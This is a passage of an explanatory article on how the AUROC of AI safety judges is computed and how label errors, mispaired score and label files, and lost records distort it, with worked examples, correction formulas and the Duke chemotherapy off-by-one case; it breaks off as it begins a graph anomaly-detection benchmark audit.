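# Join and labelling errors in the AUROC of AI safety judges, and how to audit an evaluation pipeline

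## How a safety judge's AUROC is computed

A safety judge is a language model or classifier that scores a text for harm or misbehaviour. The text may be a user's prompt, a chatbot's response or the full transcript of an AI agent at work. To test a judge, an evaluator runs it on texts that already have reference answers (harmful or benign), known as gold labels, and compares its scores with those labels. Evaluators usually report the result as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), a number between 0 and 1. A judge that scores at random gets about 0.5, and one that scores every harmful text above every benign text gets 1.

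A safety judge's AUROC depends on both the judge and the code that computes it. The program has to extract the score from the judge's reply, match it to the gold label for the same text, and treat the correct one of the two labels as "harmful". If it gets any of these steps wrong, it will usually still run and print a plausible value such as 0.8. An auditor deciding whether to trust an AUROC therefore has to start with how the program computes it.

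### What judges score, and who relies on them

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge built on a large language model (LLM) as a function that takes one or more samples and a context (instructions, criteria, perhaps worked examples) and returns a score, a label, a ranking or a written rationale. Safety judges mostly take one sample at a time and return a label or a score.

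*RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compares three ready-made safety judges. Meta's Llama Guard 3 outputs "safe" or "unsafe". Google's ShieldGemma gives a probability that a text violates each of four policies (dangerous content, harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content), and the benchmark counts the text as unsafe if any probability exceeds 0.5. Allen AI's WildGuard assesses whether a response is a refusal and whether it is harmful. Other judges are general-purpose models prompted with a short instruction.

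In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) observe that most safety research uses automated classifiers as judges because human annotators are expensive, and that research groups use so many different judges that results are hard to compare across papers. They ran two of these judges, one from the HarmBench benchmark and one from StrongREJECT, on 5,269,564 model responses. The attack success rates from the two judges differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 judgments by hand whenever an attack or defence is new.

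All of a paper's safety results can depend on one judge. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), one judge produced every harmful-response rate and attack success rate. The researchers also used it to clean their training data. When they tested it on 200 responses, it agreed with human labels on 93%, and in 13 of the 14 disagreements it had passed a response that people called unsafe. Other judges do much worse. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) compares judges of three sizes with human labels on 194 responses. The largest reached a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of only 0.38, and the two smaller ones failed to rank the tested models as people did.

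People therefore want to measure the judge itself, and they often use AUROC. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the primary metric in a test of one detector, Jev, across 44 benchmarks. Companies that deploy models may rely on it too. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes a check that a deployer might run on a guardrail, a detector that screens a model's live traffic. The guardrail qualifies for the check if its AUROC is at least 0.75 before the underlying model changes, and it fails if its AUROC afterwards is below 0.70. These thresholds are only 0.05 apart, so an evaluation error of that size could decide the result by itself.

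### One record through the pipeline

An invented record, r06, starts with a prompt asking for help opening a neighbour's front door. The model under test responds with some usable instructions and a disclaimer. The evaluation program saves the prompt and response under the identifier r06, pastes both into the judge's template and sends the completed template to the judge.

The format of the judge's reply depends on the template. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) uses a template that instructs the judge to decide whether the response complies with the harmful request and to return a small structured reply with a "yes" or "no" and a reason. The researchers used that judge on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and four other benchmarks. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), the judge returns a single word, SAFE or HARMFUL, which the program turns into 0 or 1. The judge in *Detecting Is Not Resolving* rates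 responses from 0 to 3, and the researchers count a rating of 2 or more as dangerous.

The parsing step turns the judge's reply into a number. Al Masoud and colleagues list it under post-processing, along with standardizing labels and combining several runs of the judge. If the program cannot read a score from a reply, that is a parse failure, and the program needs a rule for handling it.

AUROC can work with bare zeros and ones, but it is more informative when the scores have finer steps, which a judge that writes only "safe" or "unsafe" does not provide. A language model assigns a probability to each word or word-piece it might write next, and an evaluator can use that probability as the score. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of guard models adapted to a local linguistic context, does this with the first token of the reply. It uses the scores to compute a related measure, the area under the precision-recall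 curve, but the same method works for AUROC. The score must always be the probability of "unsafe", whichever word the model writes. Suppose that for r06 it is 0.60.

The gold label is stored elsewhere, usually in a file that other people made at another time. Sometimes it comes from a human reader. For *When Do Model Internals Help?*, one author read all 624 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts and called 366 harmful and 258 safe. Against those labels the judge raised 6 false alarms and missed 3 harmful responses, for an accuracy of 98.6%. In other cases the gold label is the output of a rule or another model. Of the 44 benchmarks that Guo and colleagues assembled, 20 use a rule as the reference scorer and 24 use an LLM judge. An AUROC against labels of this kind measures agreement with the rule or model that produced them. Whether it also measures the detection of harm depends on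 how well people have checked that rule or model.

Two human-labelled sets from 2024 are now commonly used to test judges. HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues, has a validation set of responses labelled by three annotators. StrongREJECT, by Souly and colleagues, has a human set of 1,361 responses from four generators, with five annotators on each response. Guo and colleagues used both sets. On StrongREJECT, Jev agreed with the human labels about as well as the benchmark's own scorer did (kappa of 0.809 against 0.811). "HarmBench" and "StrongREJECT" each refer to a collection of prompts, an automated judge and a set of human labels, which causes some confusion. Guo and colleagues' own benchmark also contains 100 StrongREJECT items, but these are responses from a different model and are separate from the human set. When a report gives an AUROC "on StrongREJECT", an auditor should ask which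 labels the evaluators used.

At this point the score file has a row with r06 and 0.60, and the label file has a row with r06 and "harmful". The join matches each score row to its label row using a join key, here the identifier. Some programs instead use positional pairing, which matches the first score with the first label, the second with the second, and so on. This works as long as nobody has sorted, filtered or shuffled one of the lists.

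The last step is to compute the AUROC. In Python, many evaluators use *roc_auc_score* from scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library. The function takes an array of labels and an array of scores, and returns one number. Neither array includes identifiers, so only position links a score of 0.60 to its label, "harmful", and the function cannot detect when a score is paired with another example's label.

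### The curve and the pairs

This example uses ten responses, so the whole calculation can be done by hand. The responses below are in file order, so r06 is the sixth, and are labelled H for harmful or B for benign.

| Record | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Gold label | H | B | H | B | B | H | B | B | H | B |

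Harmful is the positive class, which the judge should score higher. Turning scores into decisions requires picking a threshold and flagging everything at or above it. With a threshold of 0.5, the judge flags records 1, 3, 4 and 6. It catches three of the four harmful responses, a true positive rate of 0.75, and wrongly flags one of the six benign ones, a false positive rate of about 0.17. A lower threshold catches more harmful responses but also flags more benign ones.

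The ROC curve plots that trade-off for every possible threshold, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. Radar engineers devised it in the Second World War to judge how well operators and equipment detected enemy objects, which is why it is called the "receiver operating characteristic" curve. For the ten responses, the curve starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is above 0.95 and the judge flags nothing. As the threshold falls, the curve rises to 0.25 at record 1 and to 0.50 at record 3. Record 4 is benign, so the curve moves one sixth to the right. It rises to 0.75 at record 6, moves right again at record 7, and reaches 1 at record 9. The four remaining benign records move it along the top to the right-hand corner.

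The AUROC is the area under this staircase. Each benign record contributes a strip one sixth wide, whose height is the share of harmful records that score above that record. The height is 0.50 for record 4, 0.75 for record 7, and 1 for the other four. The heights add up to 5.25, so the AUROC is 5.25 / 6 = 0.875.

Described this way, the area is already a count of pairs. Four harmful and six benign responses make 24 pairs with one of each. The judge orders a pair correctly if the harmful member has the higher score. Records 1 and 3 outscore all six benign responses, record 6 outscores five of them, and record 9 outscores four. That makes 21 correct pairs out of 24, which is 0.875 again. In general:

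AUROC = (correctly ordered pairs + half the tied pairs) ÷ (harmful records × benign records)

The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful record scores above a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) is the classic account of this equivalence, written for radiologists who were plotting ROC curves without a clear idea of what the area meant. Hanley and McNeil took the result from earlier work in signal detection and pointed out that its proof assumes nothing about how the scores are distributed. The AUROC is also the Wilcoxon statistic, which statisticians already used to test whether one group tends to have higher values than another.

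In their worked example, one reader rated 109 CT images, 51 abnormal and 58 normal, on a five-step scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". This gives 2,958 pairs of one abnormal and one normal image. The reader rated the abnormal image higher in 2,487 pairs and gave both images the same rating in 310. Counting each tie as half, the total is 2,642 and the area is 0.893. Hanley and McNeil also give a formula for the standard error, which is 0.032 for the CT reader. For the ten responses above it is about 0.11, so the 0.875 is an imprecise estimate, but the set is useful as an example because it is small enough to see every pair.

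The AUROC formula does not specify which class should score higher. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) defines AUROC as the probability that a safe model's score exceeds an unsafe one's, which suits a scale on which high means safe. The opposite definition suits a scale on which high means unsafe. Either is fine, but mixing them in one pipeline turns an AUROC of 0.875 into 0.125.

### Why the number hides faults

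Suppose a bug in the program swaps the scores of records 6 and 7, which are adjacent in the file. The harmful response now has a score of 0.40 and the benign one 0.60. This leaves 20 of the 24 pairs in the right order, for an AUROC of 0.833. A slightly weaker judge could produce the same AUROC with no bug, so a reader can't detect the error from the AUROC alone.

Larger faults are often just as hard to detect. If scores and labels are unrelated, the AUROC comes out near 0.5, and someone will probably investigate. If only some of the records are randomly mismatched, the AUROC falls on average between 0.5 and the true figure, a range that also contains the AUROCs of many working judges. Wrong gold labels often pull the AUROC towards 0.5 too, while a judge's access to the labels pushes it towards 1. A join that loses half the records at random leaves the AUROC unchanged on average, so only the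 row count would reveal the loss.

The AUROC also ignores the scale of the scores. Dividing all ten scores by 10 keeps every pair in the same order, so the AUROC is still 0.875, but a deployer with a threshold of 0.5 would now flag nothing. *When No Benchmark Exists* treats this as an advantage, with good reason, because recalibrating a judge shifts its scores up or down without changing the AUROC, so one can compare judges that use the scale differently. However, a scaling mistake doesn't change the AUROC either, so the metric can't reveal it. Guo and colleagues found that the detector Jev ranked examples well, with a median AUROC of 0.886 for a generic question across 31 benchmarks, but its probabilities were off by enough that a threshold chosen on one benchmark did not carry over to another.

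AUROC also does not depend on a threshold. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) reports it because it measures how well the scores separate real jailbreaks (successful attempts to get round a model's safety training) from failed ones, without relying on a lucky or unlucky choice of threshold. But applying a threshold produces a list of mistakes that a person can check. *When Do Model Internals Help?* reports 98.6% accuracy on 624 responses, which leaves nine wrong verdicts to read in a few minutes. A mismatched label has a fair chance of being among them, since it would plainly contradict the text. An AUROC on the same responses would be computed from 94,428 pairs, and standard software does not list the ones in the wrong order. AUROC also does not show how the judge behaves at the threshold a deployer sets. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes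 Under Backbone Updates* counts a guardrail as damaged when a model update at least doubles or at least halves its false positives at a fixed threshold, and the AUROC can stay the same in either case.

If a labelling fault gives every record the same gold label, there are no pairs with opposite labels to count, and the AUROC is undefined. A correctly labelled dataset can also contain only one class. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* had one such dataset and compared jailbreak rates on it instead.

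## How far wrong labels move an AUROC

Suppose a safety judge has a true AUROC of 0.90, but some of the gold labels in the test set are wrong. The measured AUROC will usually be lower, by an amount that depends on two error rates. The first, a, is the share of records labelled harmful that are truly benign. The second, b, is the share of records labelled benign that are truly harmful. An auditor could estimate a by rereading a random sample of the records labelled harmful and counting the benign ones, and b the same way from the records labelled benign.

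Both rates are fractions of the texts that were given a particular label. A labeller's error rates are instead fractions of the texts that truly belong to a class, such as the fraction of truly benign texts that the labeller called harmful. When harmful texts are rare, the two kinds of rate can differ greatly.

### The four kinds of pair

An AUROC is computed over pairs of records, one labelled harmful and one labelled benign. If some labels are wrong, each record in a pair could really be harmful or benign, which gives four possible cases. In the table below, A is the judge's true AUROC.

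| Record labelled harmful is | Record labelled benign is | Share of all pairs | Chance that the record labelled harmful scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| truly harmful | truly benign | (1 − a)(1 − b) | A |
| truly harmful | truly harmful | (1 − a)b | 1/2 |
| truly benign | truly benign | a(1 − b) | 1/2 |
| truly benign | truly harmful | ab | 1 − A |

When both labels are right, the judge orders the pair correctly with probability A, by definition. When both records are truly harmful or both are truly benign, each is equally likely to score higher, so the pair counts as correct half the time. When both labels are wrong, the pair counts as correct only if the judge scores the truly benign record above the truly harmful one.

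Multiplying each share by its chance and adding the four products gives:

reported AUROC = (1 − a − b) × true AUROC + (a + b)/2

Suppose a judge's true AUROC is 0.90, 10% of the records labelled harmful are actually benign (a = 0.10), and 5% of those labelled benign are actually harmful (b = 0.05). Pairs with two correct labels make up 85.5% of the total and contribute 0.7695 to the measured AUROC. Pairs of two harmful records contribute 0.0225, pairs of two benign records contribute 0.0475, and pairs with both labels wrong contribute 0.0005. The measured AUROC is the sum, 0.84.

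Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) proved this formula in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, while studying how to train classifiers on unreliable labels. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019) broke the result down by type of pair, much as the table does, in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*.

The error rates a and b affect the measured AUROC only through their sum, so it doesn't matter which label is less reliable. In the example, the true AUROC is 0.40 above chance (0.5), and the wrong labels multiply that distance by 0.85, which reduces it to 0.34. If a + b is 1, the distance is zero and every judge has a measured AUROC of 0.5, however good it is. If a + b is above 1, good judges have a measured AUROC below 0.5.

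All of this assumes that, within each true class, label errors do not depend on the judge's score. The mislabelled harmful records must be a random draw from all the harmful records with respect to the judge's scores, and likewise for the benign ones. Otherwise, both the formula and the chances in the table are wrong.

### Working back to the true figure

Turning the formula round gives an estimate of the true AUROC from the reported one:

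true AUROC = (reported AUROC − (a + b)/2) ÷ (1 − a − b)

With 0.84 and a + b = 0.15, this is 0.765 / 0.85 = 0.90, as it should be.

Jain, White and Radivojac (2017) tested this correction on real data in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*. They studied datasets in which some examples are labelled positive and all the unlabelled ones are treated as negative. An evaluator who treats every unflagged transcript as benign does the same. In one test, on data about bank customers, a quarter of the examples labelled positive were really negative, and about 10% of those labelled negative were really positive. A classifier trained and tested on the correct labels had an AUROC of 0.884. With the wrong labels, the AUROC was 0.744, close to the 0.749 that the formula predicts.

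When Jain and colleagues corrected the bank figure using the true error rates, they came within about 0.01 of the right answer. In practice nobody knows the true rates, so they also tried estimating them from the data. Correcting with the estimated rates still helped over their twelve datasets taken together. But on the bank data with no false positives in the list, the estimates were bad enough to make the corrected figure worse than the uncorrected one. The average error rose from 0.042 to 0.088 or 0.115, depending on the estimation method.

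Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2021) point out in *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* that no algorithm can identify the error rates from the noisy labels alone without restrictive extra conditions. A reported AUROC of 0.84 could come from a judge with a true AUROC of 0.84 and perfect labels, a judge with a true AUROC of 0.90 and a + b = 0.15, or a perfect judge and a + b = 0.32. Distinguishing these cases requires evidence from outside the evaluation, normally from raters who relabel a random sample without seeing the judge's scores.

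An auditor can reasonably use the inverse, then, if the rates come from such a sample and there is no sign that label errors depend on the score. The correction is more reliable when a + b is small, because dividing by 1 − a − b magnifies any estimation error. In the example, estimating a + b as 0.20 when it is really 0.15 raises the corrected AUROC from 0.90 to 0.925. If a + b is really 0.56, overestimating it by the same 0.05 raises the corrected AUROC by about twice as much.

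The inverse also provides a check on its own assumption. No AUROC can exceed 1, so a + b can't be larger than 2 × (1 − reported AUROC), apart from sampling error. For a reported AUROC of 0.84, the limit is 0.32. If relabelling gives a larger sum, the corrected figure exceeds 1, and Jain and colleagues treat such impossible values as a sign that the assumptions may not hold. They also recommend publishing the corrected figure alongside the uncorrected one, which is sensible because the uncorrected figure is computed from the files without those assumptions.

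### Shuffled labels, reversed labels and rare positives

The formula applies to bugs in the evaluation program as well as labellers' mistakes, because attaching a correct label to the wrong record mislabels that record.

Suppose a share m of the rows have had their labels shuffled among themselves, perhaps because someone re-sorted part of one file. Let the base rate (the share of records that are truly harmful) be p, in the shuffled rows as in the rest. Shuffling does not change how many records have each label. Among the records labelled harmful, a share m come from the shuffled rows, and of those a share 1 − p are truly benign, so a = m(1 − p). By the same reasoning b = mp. The sum is m whatever the base rate, and therefore:

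reported AUROC = (1 − m) × true AUROC + m/2

Shuffling the labels on a fifth of the rows lowers an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.82. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, prove the same relationship for the best AUROC any model could achieve. They inject random labels into real datasets to test methods for estimating that best value.

A serious mismatch can leave very few labels visibly wrong. At a base rate of 2%, most shuffled records that were labelled "benign" just get another "benign" label, so shuffling a fifth of the rows changes only about 0.8% of all labels, yet it lowers the AUROC by 0.08. An auditor who spot-checks 100 random labels and finds no errors therefore hasn't ruled out a serious mismatch.

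The effect of random labels on the AUROC depends on their base rate. If 2% of all records are truly harmful and a careless rater labels 10% of the records by tossing a coin, the coin tosses add far more false "harmful" labels than there are harmful records. Then a is about 0.72, b is close to zero, and an AUROC of 0.90 falls to 0.61. Shuffling the labels within the same 10% of records would preserve the base rate and lower the AUROC only to 0.86.

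Reversed labels do more damage than random ones. Imagine a test set merged from several sources, one of which codes harmful as 0 and benign as 1. That source supplies 25% of the rows, 30% of records are truly harmful in every source, and the scores have the same distributions everywhere. In a set of 1,000 records:

| | Truly harmful | Truly benign | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled harmful | 225 | 175 | a = 0.4375 |
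| Labelled benign | 75 | 525 | b = 0.125 |

The sum a + b is 0.5625, so the AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.675. Averaging the AUROCs of the sources gives 0.70, with 0.90 for three quarters of the rows and 0.10 for the quarter with reversed labels. This average is correct only when half of the records are harmful. It ignores the pairs that take one record from each source, which are a large part of all pairs in a merged set.

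This fault has raised the share of records labelled harmful from 30% to 40%, which makes that share a better clue to the fault than the AUROC. At a base rate of 2%, the same fault would raise the share to 26% and lower the AUROC to 0.52.

When harmful records are rare, even a labeller who is right on 99% of records can substantially lower the measured AUROC. Suppose 200 of 10,000 records are truly harmful, and a labeller catches all 200 but wrongly marks 1% of the 9,800 benign records, or 98, as harmful. Of the 298 records now labelled harmful, 33% are benign (a = 0.33), and no harmful records are labelled benign (b = 0). An AUROC of 0.90 then falls to about 0.77.

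The table shows how the same 1% error works out at other base rates, for a judge whose true AUROC is 0.90.

| Truly harmful records | Share of "harmful" labels that are wrong (a) | Reported AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 0.896 |
| 10% | 8% | 0.867 |
| 2% | 33% | 0.768 |
| 0.5% | 67% | 0.634 |

Harmful records mislabelled as benign barely change the AUROC. If the labeller had missed 1% of the 200 harmful records, two of the 9,802 records labelled benign would be wrong, and the AUROC would move by less than 0.0001. When a set has few positives, an auditor with limited time should reread the records labelled harmful first.

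The AUROC does not depend on the base rate when the labels are correct, but it can when some are wrong, because a and b depend on the base rate as well as on the labeller's accuracy. Two test sets labelled by the same people to the same standard can therefore give one judge quite different AUROCs. A judge might get 0.90 on a balanced benchmark and 0.77 on a sample of live traffic entirely because of labelling errors.

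### What "immune to label noise" means

The claim that label noise doesn't affect the AUROC is easy to find. The 2015 paper by Menon and colleagues has a section headed "BER and AUC are immune to corruption", where BER is the balanced error rate, the mean of the false positive and false negative rates. Pfahler, Bunse and Morik (2021), in *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification*, cite that paper for the statement that the area under the curve "is immune to CCN" (class-conditional noise, in which each true class has its own fixed chance of a wrong label).

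The claim is correct in its intended sense, which concerns ranking classifiers. As long as a + b is below 1, the formula is a straight line with a positive slope, so a classifier with a higher true AUROC also has a higher expected AUROC on the noisy labels. This is very useful for training. Pfahler and colleagues wanted to separate gamma rays from other particles in telescope recordings without relying on simulated labels. They used the part of the sky a particle came from as a crude label, which was enough to find a good scoring function because the ordering was preserved.

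Auditors usually want to know whether the reported AUROC is right, and under label noise it isn't. In the check used in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, a guardrail fails if its AUROC is below 0.70 after a model update. A guardrail with a true AUROC of 0.78 passes on clean labels. If the deployer repeats the test after the update on a fresh set with a + b = 0.30, the measured AUROC is 0.696 and the guardrail fails, although it hasn't changed.

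Even for ranking, the guarantee holds only on average. Suppose two judges have true AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.86. With the reversed source from the previous example, their measured AUROCs would average 0.675 and 0.6575 respectively, which shrinks the gap from 0.04 to less than 0.02. If the standard error stayed the same, an evaluator would need about five times as many records to tell the judges apart, and on a set of ordinary size the worse judge will quite often score higher.

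The comparison also has to use the same labels for both judges. Leaderboards that combine AUROCs from different papers don't do this. On such a leaderboard, a judge with a true AUROC of 0.86 measured on clean labels would rank above a judge with a true AUROC of 0.90 measured on labels with a + b = 0.15.

One more restriction applies when a judge is trained on noisy labels. Training software rarely maximizes the AUROC itself, because a count of pairs changes in jumps, so it uses a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama's 2019 paper shows that for many common surrogate losses the noise adds extra terms, so the best model on the noisy labels may no longer be the best on the clean labels. These terms reduce to a constant if the loss is symmetric, meaning that the penalties for a score difference and its opposite always add up to the same amount. Counting pairs,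 with ties as half, is symmetric, so the formula is exact for evaluation.

### When wrong labels raise the AUROC

So far the errors have fallen on records regardless of their scores. If they follow the scores, the AUROC can go up.

The earlier worked example had ten responses, four harmful and six benign, and an AUROC of 0.875. Suppose the gold labels contain two errors, one harmful response labelled benign and one benign response labelled harmful. Averaged over the 24 possible pairs of errors, the AUROC is 0.719, exactly what the formula gives for a = 1/4 and b = 1/6.

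Individual cases vary widely around this average. If the errors fall on the harmful response scored 0.95 and the benign one scored 0.05, the AUROC is 0.50. If they fall on the harmful response scored 0.35 and the benign one scored 0.70, every record labelled harmful outscores every record labelled benign, and the AUROC is 1. In that case the labeller made the same two mistakes as the judge, so both count as successes in the evaluation.

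A flawless judge would do worse on those labels. It would correctly rank the mislabelled benign response below the mislabelled harmful one, and the evaluation would count that pair as wrong. Its AUROC could be at most 23/24, or 0.958. The wrong labels therefore place the judge with a true AUROC of 0.875 above the perfect one, even though they were supposed to leave the ordering of judges unchanged.

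Errors that follow the score change the last column of the table of four kinds of pair. A benign record mislabelled as harmful now has a high score, so it outscores most other benign records instead of half of them. A harmful record mislabelled as benign has a low score, so it scores below most other harmful records. Both chances of 1/2 rise towards 1, and the AUROC falls less than the formula predicts, or rises. In the extreme case where the gold label is the judge's own verdict at some threshold, the AUROC is 1 whatever the texts contain.

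Something milder probably happens all the time, because people and judges tend to find the same texts difficult. For example, a judge that gives only three scores might rate 80 of 100 harmful texts high and 20 medium, and 80 of 100 benign texts low and 20 medium. Its AUROC is 0.98. Suppose the raters label every high and low text correctly, but guess on the 40 medium ones and get half of each class wrong. Then 10% of the labels in each class are wrong, but the AUROC is still 0.98, because the medium texts were already tied. The formula predicts 0.884. An auditor who applied its inverse to the observed AUROC would get 1.10, an impossible value that should stop them from using it.

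Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, examined whether the immunity holds when the chance of an error varies from text to text. In general it doesn't, and the best ranking on the noisy labels can differ from the best ranking on the true ones. They proved a weaker guarantee for errors that are most common on borderline cases and become rarer as cases get clearer, with a further condition on how the error rates of the two classes relate. They consider this a reasonable description of human labelling. Under these conditions, a judge close to the best possible on the noisy labels is also close to the best possible on the true labels, but two ordinary judges aren't guaranteed to keep their order.

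Label errors are most likely to correlate with the judge's score when the labels come from something that resembles the judge. Such labels are common in safety work, as the rule-based and LLM-judged benchmarks of Guo and colleagues show. If a safety judge and the LLM that labelled the data share a base model or a prompt, they may well misclassify the same texts, and their agreement on those errors then inflates the AUROC.

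A labelling rule can have the same effect. *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (Charoenphakdee, Wanvarie and colleagues, 2019) labels a document positive if its words are similar enough to a list of keywords. Its theory treats the wrongly labelled documents as a random draw from their true class. This assumption is hard to believe when a keyword rule is applied to harmful text, because the benign documents it mislabels are the ones full of alarming words, such as a chemistry lesson or a news report about a bombing. A judge that reacts to the same words will score those documents high.

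Even correct labels can correlate with a cue that the judge uses. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) audits benchmarks that pair a photograph with a request and label the situation safe or unsafe. In one of them, the chat part of MSSBench, unsafe photographs tend to have larger pixel dimensions, and the rule "longest side above 640 pixels means unsafe" gets 82.3% of the labels right. Every label there might be correct, and the AUROC would then be calculated correctly, but a judge could still get a high AUROC without detecting any danger. Correcting for a and b would not help.

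### What lost records do

Records that drop out of an evaluation have no label errors, but the same way of counting pairs shows what their absence does. Sort all the pairs into groups. The full AUROC must equal the average of the groups' AUROCs, each weighted by its share of the pairs:

full AUROC = sum over groups of (share of pairs × AUROC within the group)

If the groups differ only in which harmful records they contain, every harmful record takes part in the same number of pairs, so each group's weight is its share of the harmful records. Suppose 20% of the harmful records are long transcripts on which the judge does no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.50), and it ranks the other 80% against the benign records with an AUROC of 0.95. The AUROC over all the records is 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.86. If the long transcripts go missing, perhaps because they don't fit into the judge's input,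 the program prints 0.95.

The judge is the same in both cases, and every remaining record has the right score and label. Losing records at random would not have changed the AUROC on average, so whether a loss matters depends on why the records are missing. Difficult texts are often missing because of their difficulty.

Duplicate records shift the weights in the same way. If a faulty join includes each of those long transcripts three times, they make up 60 of every 140 harmful rows instead of 20 of every 100, and the AUROC drops to 0.76.

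When both classes lose records, the share of lost pairs is larger than either share of lost records. With 20% of the harmful and 10% of the benign records missing, 0.80 × 0.90 = 72% of the pairs remain. The judge might have ordered the missing 28% all correctly or all wrongly, so an AUROC of 0.95 on the remaining records is compatible with an AUROC on the full set anywhere from 0.68 to 0.96. These limits require no assumption about the missing records. Even with only 5% missing from each class, the range is 0.86 to 0.95, and nearly all of it is below the reported figure.

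## Checking that each score is paired with its own label

In the arithmetic above, a correct label attached to the wrong record distorts the AUROC as much as a labeller's mistake. It is much easier to find, though, because the auditor only has to check that the score and label belong to the same text, without judging whether the text is harmful. A few lines of code can do most of this checking.

The table below applies eight join faults to the ten responses from the earlier example. The judge's scores stay the same, and the correct AUROC is always 0.875. For the faults that involve prompts, suppose the ten responses answer five prompts, with records 1 and 2 answering the first, records 3 and 4 the second, and so on.

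| Fault | Rows | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.875 |
| Labels moved down one row | 10 | 0.458 |
| Labels moved up one row | 10 | 0 |
| One score missing, later scores moved up | 9 | 0.85 |
| Labels in text order (1, 10, 2, 3 and so on) | 10 | 0.75 |
| Scores sorted from high to low | 10 | 0.625 |
| Files joined on the prompt | 20 | 0.563 |
| Only the last label kept for each prompt | 10 | 0.313 |
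| Files joined on every column they share | 8 | 1 |

Ten responses exaggerate the swings, but several of the faults can leave a believable AUROC on a set of any size.

### Pairing by position

Positional pairing fails when the two lists are in different orders. Someone might sort the score file to see the highest scores first, then save it. Or both files might be sorted by ID, but with the IDs stored as numbers in one and as text in the other. Text is sorted character by character, which puts "10" before "2". In the ten-response set, only record 1 would then keep its own label, and the AUROC would still be 0.75.

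Sorting the files separately can also produce a perfect AUROC. If the label file lists all the harmful records first and the score file runs from high to low, pairing them by row gives every judge without tied scores an AUROC of 1, even one that scores at random.

An even smaller mistake can shift the labels by one row, such as when one program reads a header line as data, or skips the first record because it expects a header. Moving the ten labels down one row, and the last label to the top, changes the label on eight items and leaves 11 of the 24 pairs in the right order, for an AUROC of 0.458. Moving them up one row happens to put all four harmful labels on the four lowest scores. In a long file in random order, a shift in either direction pairs every score with another item's label, and the AUROC comes out near 0.5.

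Many files aren't in random order, however. Suppose a file has 300 harmful records followed by 700 benign ones. Shifting the labels by one row gives every record its neighbour's label, which is nearly always the same as its own. Only two labels change, and an AUROC of 0.90 falls to about 0.898. The shift has little effect on the AUROC until someone reorders the file.

Shifts can also start partway through a file. If the judge fails on one record and the program saves only the successful scores, every later score moves up one place. Scikit-learn would reject the lists because their lengths now differ, but Python's *zip* function, which is often used to pair lists, stops at the end of the shorter one without a warning. (Adding *strict=True* makes it raise an error.) With the score of record 4 missing, six of the nine remaining pairings are wrong, but the AUROC is 0.85, barely different from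 the correct value. In a long, randomly ordered file with a gap 40% of the way through, the last 60% of the scores are paired with the wrong labels, and by the shuffling formula an AUROC of 0.90 falls to 0.66.

### An off-by-one error in cancer research

In the mid-2000s, researchers at Duke University published genetic signatures meant to predict which chemotherapy drug would work best for a patient. Two statisticians, Baggerly and Coombes, tried to reproduce the results and could not. In *Microarrays* (2007), they reported that the published gene lists were wrong because of an off-by-one indexing error. For example, a list gave probe set (the group of sensors on a chip that measures one gene) 1881_at instead of 1882_at. Potti (2007), replying for the Duke group, accepted that software problems had shifted the match between probe identifiers and gene names by one, but disputed other criticisms,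 arguing that the statisticians had not followed the group's methods precisely.

The shifted identifiers belonged to real probe sets, so the lists looked normal. Similarly, a column of shifted gold labels still contains only "harmful" and "benign", in the right proportions.

*Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (Baggerly and Coombes, 2009) presented five case studies from this line of research, which clinical trials were already using to assign patients to treatments. Baggerly and Coombes concluded that the most common errors are simple ones, such as row or column offsets. Finding them took a lot of work, including matching published heatmaps (colour charts of gene activity) to work out which samples and genes the original researchers had used.

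The institutions eventually halted the trials, and journals retracted several of the papers. *Reproducible Data Analysis With R in Laboratory Hematology* says that a row shift in a spreadsheet probably caused the offset, and also mentions reversed labels for treatment-sensitive and treatment-resistant patients. Because there were several errors, the case doesn't show how much harm the shift did by itself, but it does show how long such errors can persist. According to *Five selfish reasons to work reproducibly*, any co-author could have found the problems on a laptop before submission, because patient numbers differed and some samples appeared several times with conflicting annotations. Counting rows and checking for duplicate keys would have revealed both problems.

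### A benchmark that reshuffled its labels

Lu and Yan (2026), in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, audited released code for graph-level anomaly detection and measured how a pairing fault changed the AUROC while the scores stayed fixed. Each record in this task is an entire graph, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and a detector should give unusual graphs higher scores. These detectors aren't safety judges, but their evaluation also computes an AUROC from a list of scores and a list of labels.

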